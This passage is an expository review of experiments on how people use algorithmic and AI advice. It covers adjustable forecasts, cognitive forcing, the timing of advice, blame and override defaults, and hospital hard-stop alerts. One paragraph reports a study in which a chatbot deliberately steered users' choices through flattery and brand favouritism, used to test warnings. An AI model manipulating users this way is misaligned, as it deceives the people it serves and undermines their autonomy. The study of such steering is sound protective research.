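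In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested more directly whether people change the right forecasts. They gave 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, the same test-score task and let them choose between the model's forecasts and another person's. They told participants that the two sources were equally accurate, and selected the forecasts so that the two never differed by more than two percentiles. One group had to submit the forecast unchanged, while the other could adjust it freely.

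People chose the model in 66% of cases when its forecasts were binding, and the option to adjust them raised this by 7 percentage points. But the average error was larger with adjustment, at 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4. Participants changed 63% of the forecasts. They were slightly less likely to change the worst ones, adjusting 60% of those that missed by at least 26 percentiles and 64% of the rest. They also made smaller changes to the worst forecasts when they did adjust them.

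The experiment shows that people who value the right to change a forecast may not know when to use it. Participants with that right were also more confident in the forecasts they submitted, even though those forecasts were less accurate. This does not mean that the participants were careless. They had the same facts about each student as the model did, and a forecast based on those facts misses badly when a student does much better or worse than the facts suggest. The student's profile may not have contained anything that revealed the mistake.

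Professionals may rarely change a tool's advice even when they can. The RisCanvi tool assesses the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Staff who use it can modify its assessments but agree with them 96.8% of the time, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*.

### What binding forecasts cost

Sele and Chugunova's comparison suggests that a bank could gain a little accuracy by making the model's forecasts mandatory. In the first round of the third test-score experiment, mandatory forecasts were also more accurate than those people could adjust freely, but the difference added only about one cent to the average bonus. Mandatory forecasts did not differ measurably in accuracy from those people could adjust within limits.

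People with binding forecasts were less satisfied with them than people who could make adjustments. When they could choose a method for the second round, only 12% chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 30% of people who had been able to adjust its forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that adjusting the forecasts may have raised people's opinion of the model compared with their own ability. They say the difference may also be because people with binding forecasts had made none of their own in the first round, so they had received no feedback on how badly they might do.

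Employees can respond to a mandatory forecast in more ways than participants in a short experiment can. A loan officer who resents the forecast may press for its removal or give it less weight in her decisions. An employer therefore can't assume that a mandatory tool will keep the small advantage it had in these experiments.

### When private knowledge outweighs error

In all of these forecasting experiments, the model used the same listed facts that the participants saw, which left people little to add. A loan officer may know more than the model. If the model doesn't use the supermarket's letter, only the officer can raise the bakery's forecast to account for the new contract. But she could also use that freedom to raise the forecast for a shop she likes.

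Whether adjustment helps depends on how often people have useful private knowledge and how much they do with it. Let *q* be the share of cases in which the officer knows something relevant that the model lacks. In those cases, her changes reduce the error by an average of *g*. In the other cases, her changes increase it by an average of *h*. Adjustment makes the forecasts more accurate overall when:

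*q* × *g* > (1 − *q*) × *h*

Suppose that some of the officer's 100 files contain a letter like the supermarket's. If the bank doesn't limit her changes, she uses each letter to reduce the error by $20,000, but in the other files her changes increase the error by $3,000 on average. If the bank limits her changes to $5,000, she can reduce the error by only $5,000 in a file with a letter, but in the others her changes increase it by only $500 on average.

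The harm can shrink that much because a change made for no good reason moves the forecast towards the truth about as often as away from it. Small changes of this kind largely cancel out, but large ones do more damage because they often overshoot even when they go in the right direction.

| Files with a letter, out of 100 | Change in average error, binding forecasts | Change in average error, limited adjustment | Change in average error, free adjustment |
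|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | +$225 | +$1,850 |
| 10 | 0 | −$50 | +$700 |
| 20 | 0 | −$600 | −$1,600 |

The bank does best with binding forecasts when letters are rare, limited adjustment when they are somewhat more common, and free adjustment when they are common. Free adjustment starts to beat binding forecasts at about 13 letters. The result of an all-or-nothing choice would depend on how well the officer forecasts alone, but it is a poor way to use the letters because she would have to give up the model's help on all 100 files.

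The officer could do even better if she changed only the forecasts in files with a letter. If 10 files had letters, this would cut the average error by $2,000, whereas letting her change any forecast raised it by $700. The bank could find out where her changes help by keeping the model's original forecasts and later comparing both those and her adjusted forecasts with actual sales.

A limit on the size of changes can also block the best ones. In their working paper, Dietvorst and colleagues cite research by Fildes and others on supply-chain companies, where experts' large adjustments made forecasts more accurate and their small ones did not. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that in such work it may be better to limit how many forecasts people can change, but not how much they can change each one. That rule did not improve accuracy in the airline experiment, but the participants there had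 no special knowledge of air travel to justify large changes.

Some people may improve on a model even without extra facts. In the bicycle experiment, 68 of the 280 participants had smaller average errors than the model, and 67 of them had seen its forecasts. Bohlen and colleagues take this to mean that people can find and correct a model's weaknesses once they see its output. Luck could explain some of these successes, since each person made only 20 forecasts. On average, people who could adjust the forecasts freely were off by 100 bicycles, those offered limited adjustment by 110, and those offered the fixed model by 128. The model was off by about 80, so most of the benefit again came from staying close to it.

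### Control over how the model is built

Users can also have a say in building the model without being able to change its individual forecasts. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a different paper also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, call this process control. They compared it with outcome control, a say in how the model's predictions are used in the final decision, as in the adjustable forecasts above. Some of their participants, who came from two online platforms, could choose the algorithm used to train the model, and some could change which facts it used as inputs.

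Letting people choose the training algorithm reduced algorithm aversion, but letting them change the inputs did not. This fits better with the idea that people value having some say than with the idea that they want to add what they know. Choosing the inputs seems a more natural way for a loan officer to add knowledge, and few users are likely to know which training algorithm suits the task. Process and outcome control together reduced aversion no more than either did alone, which also suggests that a little control is enough.

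Cheng and Chouldechova only partly replicated the earlier work on outcome control, and they note that such studies are hard to reproduce. The later bicycle experiment did reproduce the main effect on people's choices. More than one research group has therefore found evidence that people prefer adjustable forecasts, but the strength of that preference may depend on the task and on where researchers recruit participants.

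Process control might suit an organisation that wants staff to accept a model but not to change individual forecasts. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reports that in business forecasting, letting people select the model can increase their satisfaction and reduce the changes they make afterwards. They do not always pick the best model but are often good at avoiding the worst. However, a say in the model's design would help the officer with the supermarket's letter only if the model could use letters.

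### Choosing teammates

When people are free to decline advice, their preferences can matter as much as their knowledge. Someone choosing colleagues for a project may know who is reliable, but may also favour people who resemble them. In *Shaping Collaborations with Algorithms*, Gomez-Zara, Kam and colleagues (2026) studied this with 332 people, who formed 83 teams. Each team had 30 minutes to design a campaign to recruit volunteer drivers for cancer patients.

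The researchers varied whether the software assigned people to teams or let them choose, and whether it took account of differences between members. In two of the four arrangements, the software assigned the teams, at random in one and to mix ages, genders, races and skills in the other. In the remaining two, people searched for teammates and invited them from a ranked list. One list ranked candidates by how well they matched the search. The other also moved up candidates who would make the team more varied, but people could still invite anyone available.

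People using the ordinary list tended to choose teammates similar to themselves. The reordered list still left the choice to them, but it led them to choose more people who differed from them. Their teams performed better than those formed with the ordinary list.

People in the two arrangements with a choice knew they could choose their teammates, but they did not notice the influence of the reordering. A person can't deliberately override a preference built into a list if she doesn't know it is there. Gomez-Zara and colleagues raise this as a problem for users' autonomy, even where the team benefits.

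The evidence on team performance is weaker than one would expect from the number of participants. The researchers randomly assigned whole sessions of 30 to 50 people to an arrangement, so each arrangement probably had only two or three sessions. A session with unusually able or talkative people could have affected several teams at once. The researchers also chose the number of teams to detect a large effect. Finally, a brief task among people who mostly did not work together gives little indication of how such teams would perform over months.

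## The moment at which the advice appears

Even a loan officer who is free to change the model's advice may misjudge the bakery if she sees the advice too early. If "refuse" is the first thing she reads, she may go through the accounts looking for reasons to refuse. Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for the pull that an early figure or answer has on later judgments. She may also stop reading before she reaches the supermarket's letter, because the tool has already given her an answer. Designers have tried to prevent both problems by changing when the advice appears.

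### Five ways to order the same decision

Concurrent advice is the quickest arrangement and makes the officer unlikely to miss advice that would have corrected her, but it does nothing to prevent anchoring or shallow reading.

A tool can show the file immediately and delay the recommendation by, say, 30 seconds. This gives the user time to look at the accounts before she has an answer to accept. But the delay doesn't force her to look at them, and she may do something else while she waits.

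On-demand advice lets users decide easy cases without the model's influence. But they may not ask for advice when they should, because people who are confidently wrong see no need for help.

If a loan officer must decide before she sees the advice, she has to engage with the file and form her own judgment, which she can then compare with the advice. But once she has committed to making the loan, she may defend that decision against good advice.

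A tool can also have the user enter a decision first and show the recommendation only if it differs. This interrupts the user less often, and in a yes-or-no decision each interruption means that either the user or the model is wrong. If both make the same mistake, nothing prompts the user to reconsider.

### Where cognitive forcing came from

Cognitive forcing is older than AI advice. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) trace it to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make professionals pause before they act on a first impression. A doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the obvious one.

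In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied cognitive forcing to AI advice. Their participants made choices about nutrition with an AI's help. In the ordinary designs, the recommendation and an explanation appeared straight away. The forcing designs made people wait for the AI's input, ask for it, or decide first and then reconsider. People using the forcing designs followed wrong recommendations less often than people using the ordinary ones.

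This result doesn't show which of the forcing designs worked. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, point out that Buçinca and colleagues reported a combined effect for the on-demand design and the others. That combined effect also includes the delay, which may have contributed a lot or very little.

People also disliked the designs that protected them best, often finding them frustrating, complex or cumbersome, according to Ghosh and colleagues. If a bank let its officers vote on which screen to use, they might therefore choose one that lets more mistakes through.

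Ghosh and colleagues found another mismatch between what people prefer and what works. They tested forcing questions with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. The AI produced a plan and a draft, and some participants had to answer short questions about the plan before they could review the draft. Questions about the plan's unstated assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental effort, but participants thought it more helpful to consider what would happen if a step in the plan changed. Asking both kinds of question worked less well than asking about assumptions alone.

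### Asking for advice about faces

Kokje and colleagues tested on-demand advice separately. Participants recruited online in Germany decided whether pairs of photographs showed the same man, much as a passport officer does. An AI labelled each pair "match" or "mismatch" and was right on 92.5% of them. Participants knew that the AI could be wrong, but not how often.

In the first experiment, 80 people judged 160 pairs each. For half of the pairs, the AI's answer appeared with the photographs (concurrent advice). For the other half, people had to press a key to see it (on-demand advice), which they did 26.5% of the time. Overall accuracy was about the same either way. When the AI was right, people did slightly better with concurrent advice, because with on-demand advice they sometimes didn't request an answer that would have corrected them. When it was wrong, they did slightly better with on-demand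 advice, though that difference could be due to chance.

People were more likely to follow the AI's answer when they had asked for it than when it appeared automatically. On pairs where the AI was wrong, they did best when they had not asked. They presumably asked about the pairs they found hardest, and someone without a firm view has little reason to reject an answer, so asking need not have made them more trusting. This suggests that providing advice only on demand protects people least from the AI's mistakes when they are unsure.

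In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer. The AI's similarity score for the two faces appeared automatically for half of the pairs and only on request for the rest. People requested the score for 12.6% of the pairs where they had the choice, and followed the AI less often when they did. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people ask for an answer when they are undecided, and for supporting information when they doubt an answer they already have.

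Those doubts had some basis, since people requested the score for 20% of the pairs where the AI was wrong and 12% of those where it was right. But the AI was right so often that nearly nine in ten requests were still for pairs it had judged correctly. People who had requested the score also rejected correct answers more often. Overall accuracy again did not change.

### Advice only after a disagreement

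In the third experiment, 86 people each judged 120 pairs, a third of them alone and a third with concurrent advice. For the remaining third, they answered first, and only if the AI's answer differed did they see it and have the chance to change their own. Both forms of advice improved accuracy. Accuracy was 92.3% with concurrent advice and 93.2% with advice only on disagreement, a difference that could be due to chance.

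People changed their answer in 44% of the disagreements. Kokje and colleagues conclude that people follow advice less when it contradicts an answer they have already given. However, the comparison with concurrent advice is uneven, because concurrent advice also appeared for the many easy pairs on which the person and the AI would have agreed anyway, while the other arrangement showed advice only when they disagreed. When the researchers included the pairs on which first answers matched the AI's, agreement was higher in the disagreement-only arrangement than with concurrent advice.

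People were also fairly good at choosing when to switch. They switched in 59% of the cases where their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, but in only 16% of the cases where their first answer was right and the AI was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues call the 59% relative AI reliance, and the 84% of cases where people kept a right answer against wrong advice relative self-reliance.

The next table converts the published percentages into mistakes per 1,000 pairs.

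| | Concurrent advice | Advice only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes when the AI was right (925 pairs) | 56 | 40 |
| Mistakes when the AI was wrong (75 pairs) | 21 | 28 |
| All mistakes | 77 | 68 |

In 19 of the 28 cases in the middle row, the person's first answer matched the AI's mistake, so no advice appeared. In the other nine, the person was right at first and switched to the AI's wrong answer. Kokje and colleagues count only these nine as over-reliance but count all 21 cases under concurrent advice, which makes the disagreement-only design look much safer.

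The 21 mistakes probably include many that people would have made without advice. The first answers in the disagreement-only arrangement suggest that people working alone would have got about 19 of the 75 pairs wrong. Concurrent advice may therefore have added only about two mistakes, whereas advice after a disagreement added nine. These estimates are rough because each person saw just three pairs with a wrong AI answer in each arrangement. Still, they don't fit the researchers' general conclusion that later advice reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance. In this experiment, the disagreement-only arrangement reduced mistakes when the AI was right and increased them when it was wrong.

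### Judging before the recommendation appears

Making a judgment before seeing the advice had a clearer benefit in an experiment with trainee teachers. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026), 240 students at a Chinese university read 12 descriptions of classroom situations. For each, they chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. A decision counted as right only if both choices matched the answer an expert panel had approved.

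One description was of a student who rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation was to call on students at random, on the grounds that the student's silence was a sign of low engagement. The experts thought silence alone was too little evidence of this. A trainee could therefore catch the mistake by reading the description closely.

Yan randomly assigned the students to three groups. One group recorded a judgment, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. Another saw the recommendation with the description, recorded a judgment, and then could reread the description and revise their judgment. The third worked without AI. Both groups with AI received six right recommendations and six misleading ones. The main analysis covered 218 students, after Yan excluded those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly.

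| | Judge-first | Recommendation first |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions after a misleading recommendation | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Decisions that copied a misleading recommendation in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Right decisions after a right recommendation | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Students who saw a misleading AI recommendation before making their own judgment did worse than students without AI. Those who made their own judgment first did about as well as students without AI, so the misleading advice seems to have done them little harm on average.

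The bottom row suggests that judging first cost almost nothing when the advice was right, but this estimate is imprecise. The confidence interval is compatible with a gain of about 3 percentage points or a loss of about 12. That matters because half of the recommendations were misleading, which would be an extraordinary failure rate for a tool in use. If *w* is the share of advice that is wrong and *c* is the loss in percentage points when the advice is right, judging first raises overall accuracy when:

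*w* × 16.2 > (1 − *w*) × *c*

With the observed loss of 1 point, judging first gives a net gain if more than about 6% of the advice is wrong. If the loss were 12 points, that threshold would be about 43%. The experiment gives good reason to expect that judging first protects against bad advice, but it can't show whether a school with a fairly accurate tool would gain overall.

The study also can't show why judging first helped. The students who judged first had to work out an answer, commit to it, and compare it with the recommendation, and any of these steps may have helped. Extra time is an unlikely explanation, since the recommendation-first group spent somewhat longer on the task. Yan did not register the analysis plan in advance or conceal the group allocation, but the result held when the analysis included the excluded students. A test without AI about two weeks later was inconclusive.

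### AI summaries above customer reviews

Some screens show the AI's output beside the material it came from, and the designer has to decide which to put first. Amazon, for example, puts an AI summary of customer reviews before the reviews. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested how much this order matters in a study of 278 people in the United States.

The participants imagined buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. They rated each product after reading its description, again after seeing either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and once more after seeing the other source. The researchers used positive and negative versions of both sources, so the two agreed for some products and conflicted for others.

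The AI summary moved people's attitudes towards its verdict by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews and 0.4 points when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second. When the two sources conflicted, people moved further towards the reviews than towards the summary.

An early summary can therefore shape a first impression, but reviews can still change it. Participants in the experiment had to look at both sources, whereas a customer on a real shopping page may read the summary and stop. Wang and colleagues cite research in which people who saw AI summaries of search results were less likely to click on the links below. The order may therefore matter more on a real shopping page than in the experiment.

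People also underestimated the summary's influence. It moved their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28% of cases, but they ranked it the more helpful of the two in only 16%. Someone who says she ignores AI summaries may sincerely think little of them and still be influenced by them.

A dog leash has no correct rating, so the experiment measured influence rather than over-reliance. It measured how much each source changed people's ratings when it appeared, so it doesn't show how much of an early summary's influence remained after they had read the reviews.

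### Advice in place of "I don't know"

An officer who can't decide whether to lend to the bakery may be able to say that she doesn't know and ask for more information. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments, with 3,132 participants in total, on how an AI's answer affects people's use of this option.

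Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could leave a question blank or write that they didn't know. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI would answer incorrectly, and it nearly always did. In the first four experiments, participants with access to the AI could request its answer. In the fifth, the answer appeared automatically.

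The table gives the share of questions on which people declined to answer when they had no money at stake.

| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Requested advice from a live AI | 36% | 6% |
| Requested advice from stored AI answers | 44% | 3% |
| Requested advice, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% |
| Requested advice, no confidence ratings | 32% | 2% |
| Advice displayed automatically | 35% | 1% |

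Access to the AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers in every experiment. The advice had similar effects whether people requested it or were shown it automatically, though the researchers tested these in separate experiments and did not randomly assign people to one or the other.

The similarity is less surprising because people requested advice so often that on-demand advice was little different from concurrent advice. With no money at stake, they asked for the AI's answer on about 90% of the questions in the two experiments that report this rate, compared with 26.5% of the face pairs in Kokje and colleagues' first experiment. This may be because anyone can form an opinion by looking at two faces, but a person who never noticed the team's uniform has no basis for an answer.

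People with AI access answered more questions but got fewer of them right. When no money was at stake, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it, so some people must have accepted a wrong answer to a question they could have got right. One experiment also measured confidence, which averaged 29.6 on a 100-point scale without AI and 75.9 with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues also tried paying people 10 cents for each right answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one. People then requested less advice and gave more right answers, but they still rarely declined to answer. When the advice appeared automatically, they declined 7% of the questions, compared with 39% for people without AI. Those shown automatic advice were right on 14% of the questions and wrong on 79%, which works out to an average loss of about 39 cents over six questions. People without AI lost about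 4 cents.

The researchers argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the AI was almost always wrong. But participants did not know that the questions had been picked to defeat it. When the reward and the penalty are equal, answering makes sense if the AI seems more likely to be right than wrong, and someone who has had good experiences with chatbots might reasonably think so. The experiments show how easily an available answer can displace doubt, but not how much harm this would do with an ordinary tool. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested advice that is usually right.

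### Why forcing works in some experiments and fails in others

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence (n = 373) in which cognitive forcing also failed. Three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people low in "need for cognition", psychologists' term for the enjoyment of effortful thinking. There is little to compare this result with. In 2023, *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* described the effect of cognitive forcing on psychiatric decisions as unexplored.

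Poonsiriwong and colleagues similarly found no sign that requiring extra effort helped people resist a chatbot's steering. They asked 150 people to plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer some of their choices, for instance by flattering them or favouring a brand. People with no protection followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. A warning at the moment of steering reduced this to 53.7%. When the warning also required a written reply, the figure was 63.0%, which did not differ reliably from either of the others. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

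Part of the variation between experiments comes from how often the AI was wrong. Half of the recommendations to the trainee teachers were misleading, compared with 7.5% of the AI's answers about faces. If the teachers' AI had also been wrong 7.5% of the time, judging first would have raised their overall accuracy by only about 0.3 percentage points, assuming its effects on cases with correct advice and cases with misleading advice stayed the same. An experiment the size of Kokje and colleagues' would be unlikely to detect that gain. The two sets of results may therefore conflict less than they appear to.

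Forcing can also help only if something in the case reveals the mistake, as the trainee teachers' descriptions did. A psychiatrist predicting violence may have a file that supports either answer, and studying it longer would then not reveal whether the AI is wrong. This could explain the null result, but that is conjecture. People low in need for cognition may also do what the screen requires without giving the case any more thought.

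What a forcing design makes people do probably matters too. The trainee teachers had to work on the case itself to record a first judgment. People who must reply in writing to a warning work on the warning instead, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that this may have taken attention away from the chatbot's message, though they did not measure attention. If a bank made its officers type "I have considered the recommendation" before every decision, they would have extra work to do but could still decide without reading the file.

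## Defaults and the cost of overriding

If a bank makes its loan officers write half a page only when they approve a loan against the model's advice, the recommendation becomes the default. An officer will override it only when the case seems worth the extra writing.

A recommendation can become a default in other ways too. The tool can select "refuse" in advance, so that the officer only has to press "confirm". It can carry out the recommendation unless she vetoes it, as with the six o'clock letter. Even when both buttons are equally easy to press, the bank can make the recommendation a default by reviewing only the loans she made against advice, or by blaming her only when one of those fails.

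### How blame moves the threshold

McLaughlin and Spiess model the effect of blame, using a judge who must detain or release a defendant before trial. Let *d* be the cost of detaining someone who would have come to court and stayed out of trouble. Let *r* be the cost of releasing someone who misses court or commits a crime, and *p* the judge's estimate of the chance that this defendant would do so. Detaining has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *d*, and releasing has an expected cost of *p* × *r*. She should detain when releasing costs more:

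*p* × *r* > (1 − *p*) × *d*, or equivalently *p* > *d* ÷ (*d* + *r*)

If wrongly detaining costs 1 and wrongly releasing costs 3, she should detain when the risk is above 1 ÷ 4, or 25%.

Now suppose that the algorithm recommends detention, and that the judge bears an extra personal cost *b* if she releases the defendant anyway and turns out to be wrong. She then detains when:

*p* > *d* ÷ (*d* + *r* + *b*)

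With an extra cost of 2, her threshold for detaining falls to 1 ÷ 6, or 16.7%. A judge who puts the risk at 20% after seeing the advice would release the defendant if she feared no blame, because releasing has an expected cost of 0.6 and detaining 0.8. With blame, releasing against the advice has an expected cost to her of 1.0, so she detains. Her 20% estimate already includes whatever she learned from the algorithm, so it is the blame for going against the advice that changes her decision. The expected cost to everyone else rises from 0.6 to 0.8.

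A decision-maker can also be blamed for detaining someone the algorithm recommended releasing. The table assumes that this blame adds 2 to the cost of a wrong detention.

| | Cost of a wrong detention | Cost of a wrong release | Risk above which the judge detains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fear of blame | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| The algorithm recommends detention | 1 | 5 | 16.7% |
| The algorithm recommends release | 3 | 3 | 50% |

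A judge whose estimate lies anywhere between 16.7% and 50% now does whatever the algorithm recommends.

McLaughlin and Spiess offer two reasons why a judge might behave like this. The first is that an override may trigger an audit or a public backlash. The second is that she may feel a loss more strongly when she could have avoided it by taking the advice, since people tend to measure losses from a reference point and the recommendation can supply one. A court that stopped auditing overrides would remove only the first reason.

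The harm from this reluctance depends on how informative the advice is. In one stylised example from the paper, the judge and the algorithm each see a different number between 0 and 1, and a defendant will offend or miss court if the two numbers add up to at least 1. The algorithm recommends detention when its own number is above one half. With the costs in the first two rows of the table, the average cost per defendant is 0.375 if the judge has no advice, 0.188 if she has advice and no fear of blame, and 0.191 if she has both. Fear of blame removes little of the benefit here because the advice is so informative. If the algorithm made its recommendations at random, they would be uninformative, and fear of blame could only make her decisions worse. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings every way of giving recommendations does more harm than giving none.

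They also conclude that when people are too afraid to reject a particular recommendation, the designer should usually have the tool issue it less often, or issue no recommendation when the algorithm is unsure. Under their assumptions, the best advice for a judge who is afraid to reject a recommendation differs from the decision the algorithm would make by itself.

Paperwork deters people differently from blame because it burdens every override, not only the mistaken ones. If a form burdens the judge by an amount *k*, she releases against advice only when *p* is below (*d* − *k*) ÷ (*d* + *r*). With *k* at one third, that threshold is also 16.7%. A judge who is certain that a defendant is harmless expects no blame for releasing him, so she releases him however severe the blame for a mistake would be. But she still has to fill in the form, and if she minds that more than a wrong detention,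 she detains him. A long form can therefore stop the overrides for which people have the best grounds, though writing down a reason may also expose a bad one, a benefit this calculation leaves out.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

This model is hard to test in real courts because an algorithm's recommendation normally arrives together with its prediction. If judges change their decisions, they may be responding to what they learned from the prediction rather than to the recommendation. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found a case where the prediction came before the recommendation.

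In 2011, Kentucky scored defendants from 0 to 24 on their risk of missing court or being arrested again. Court officers read the case to a judge over the phone and could mention whether the risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24). The judge decided within a few minutes whether to require money for release. That June, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the scoring method stayed the same. A judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk".

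Albright compared decisions before and after the law in about 131,000 cases. Among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points relative to the trend among high-risk defendants, from a base of 31%. Judges could already hear the risk level before the law, so the increase suggests that the recommendation mattered for more than the information it carried. Judges evidently still overrode it in about half of the cases it covered.

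Albright also compared defendants just below the high-risk line with those just above it. After the law, those just below were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. They also had a milder risk label and fewer past felony convictions, which explains part of this gap. The gap before the law, which reflects those differences alone, was 6.5 points. Subtracting it leaves 6.2 points for the effect of the recommendation, compared with a rate of 16% for defendants just above the line.

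The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored, so the recommendation was not the only change. Albright estimated that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the rest, the recommendation itself raised release without money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points near the line, an increase of 30–40%. This range does not include sampling error, which matters because the data cover less than three months before the law. Albright also looked at people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low-risk, so the label would have added little, but their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 points, from 66%.

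Albright suggests that the recommendation protects judges from blame, because a judge can point out that she followed the state's advice if a released defendant commits a crime. In the model above, this lowers the cost of a wrong release. If it fell from 3 to 2, for example, the judge would release anyone with a risk below 33% instead of 25%. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that judges learned what the legislature wanted and went along with it. The study rules out that judges responded only to new risk information. It can't separate fear of blame from respect for the law, and it doesn't show whether the additional releases were good decisions.

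A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found a smaller effect from the same kind of reform. It reported that risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia recommended less incarceration for many defendants but had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. The brief and Albright measured different outcomes, and a large change in bail decisions need not produce an equally large change in the jail population, because some people whom a judge spares from money bail would have paid it and gone home anyway.

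### When overrides run out

An organisation can also discourage overrides by limiting how many each person makes. A bank might allow each officer ten a month, or a manager might tolerate a few before asking questions. Even if an override takes one click, using it leaves the officer with one fewer for a case that may need it more.

Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model when a caseworker in public services should override a default. In each period, the caseworker has one place to give and two households that want it. The default gives it to the household in greater need. Sometimes the other household would benefit more, and the caseworker can override the default. The gain from an override is the difference between the two benefits, or zero if the default is the better choice. She has a fixed number of overrides across all periods, and she should use one only if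 the gain now is at least as large as the expected value of saving it for later.

Take two weeks and one override. Each week, the gain is 0 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4 and 10 with probability 1/4. An override saved for the second week is worth, on average:

(1/2 × 0) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/4 × 10) = 3

In the first week, the caseworker should therefore pass up a gain of 2 and use the override on a gain of 10. This rule gives an average total gain of 4.75, compared with 4.5 if she overrides at the first opportunity, whatever its size. With three weeks and still one override, the threshold for overriding in the first week rises to 4.75 because she has more chances to get a gain of 10.

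The caseworker who accepts the 2 follows a recommendation she believes is wrong. This is over-reliance by the usual definition, but she hasn't misjudged the case, and better explanations or a warning about automation bias would not change what she does. A manager who reads her decision log would probably assume she agreed with the recommendation.

Pokharel and colleagues' main theorem is that the override rate depends on how the gains vary from case to case, not on their overall size. If every gain in the example doubles, the threshold doubles to 6 and the caseworker makes the same choices. But if the possible gains are 0, 5 and 7, with the same probabilities, the average is still 3, and she should now use the override for either positive gain. She then uses it in the first week half the time instead of a quarter of the time. Where a few cases matter far more than the rest, people with limited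 overrides should save them, and a low override rate early in the month may reflect good planning.

In the model, the caseworker sees each gain exactly and knows how often large gains occur, but a new loan officer knows neither. Pokharel and colleagues suggest that tools should help people judge when to use an override, as well as point out which cases deserve one.

### Shelter placements in St. Louis

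Pokharel and colleagues compared their model with records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households in either an emergency shelter or transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. They had no algorithm to advise them and no official limit on exceptions. The researchers trained a small decision tree on 34 facts about each household to reconstruct the caseworkers' usual practice. They counted a placement as an override if it differed from the tree's prediction.

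Caseworkers' overrides varied with recent vacancies. When one standard deviation more households than usual (about four) had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that caseworkers would move a household down from housing to a shelter were 19% lower. When one standard deviation more (about six) had left the shelters, those odds were 16% higher. Moves up to housing were more likely after housing vacancies and less likely after shelter vacancies, though the increase was small enough to be due to chance. In the model, a vacancy makes an override easier, so people should override more often.

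The odds of an override were also 24% higher on Mondays than on other weekdays, and overrides were more common in October, when the federal budget year starts, than in most later months. The model predicts that caseworkers will use more overrides early in the week or budget year when the gains from overriding are fairly even across cases. But households that wait through a weekend may be in worse shape by Monday, so caseworkers might depart from their usual practice more often even if they are not rationing overrides.

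Pokharel and colleagues stress that these results are descriptive. They are consistent with a caseworker who budgets her exceptions, but also with one who fills whichever beds are free. And because the "default" is a statistical summary of the caseworkers' own usual decisions, some of the overrides may be errors in the summary.

### Alerts that interrupt a prescription

For decades, hospitals have used software that warns doctors about problems with their orders. If a doctor orders a drug that interacts badly with another drug the patient takes, for instance, an alert appears. With a soft alert, the order goes through if she dismisses the warning, though some systems also require her to give a reason. With a hard stop, the order does not go through unless she changes it or gets an exception from someone else. The advice is the same in each case, but a hard stop makes blocking the order the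 default.

Alerts can prevent mistakes. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts*, a review of alerts in pharmacy software, found improvements in all five studies it covered. In one, the rate at which pharmacies dispensed eight dangerous drug pairs fell from 21.3 to 14.7 per 10,000 prescriptions after the alerts began. In a randomised trial of alerts based on laboratory results, 33% of the relevant prescriptions were inappropriate with the alerts and 49% without them.

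The classic evidence on hard stops is *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010), a randomised trial of an alert that blocked almost all attempts to combine warfarin, a blood thinner, with a common antibiotic that can make it cause serious bleeding. Clinicians gave up the order after 57% of the alerts, compared with 14% in the group without the hard stop. But four patients in the hard-stop group waited too long for one of the two drugs, and the researchers ended the trial early. Those patients needed a treatment that the rule was right to forbid in most other cases. The hard stop reduced one kind of error far more than a milder alert could have, but it did so by making the combination harder to order even when it was justified.

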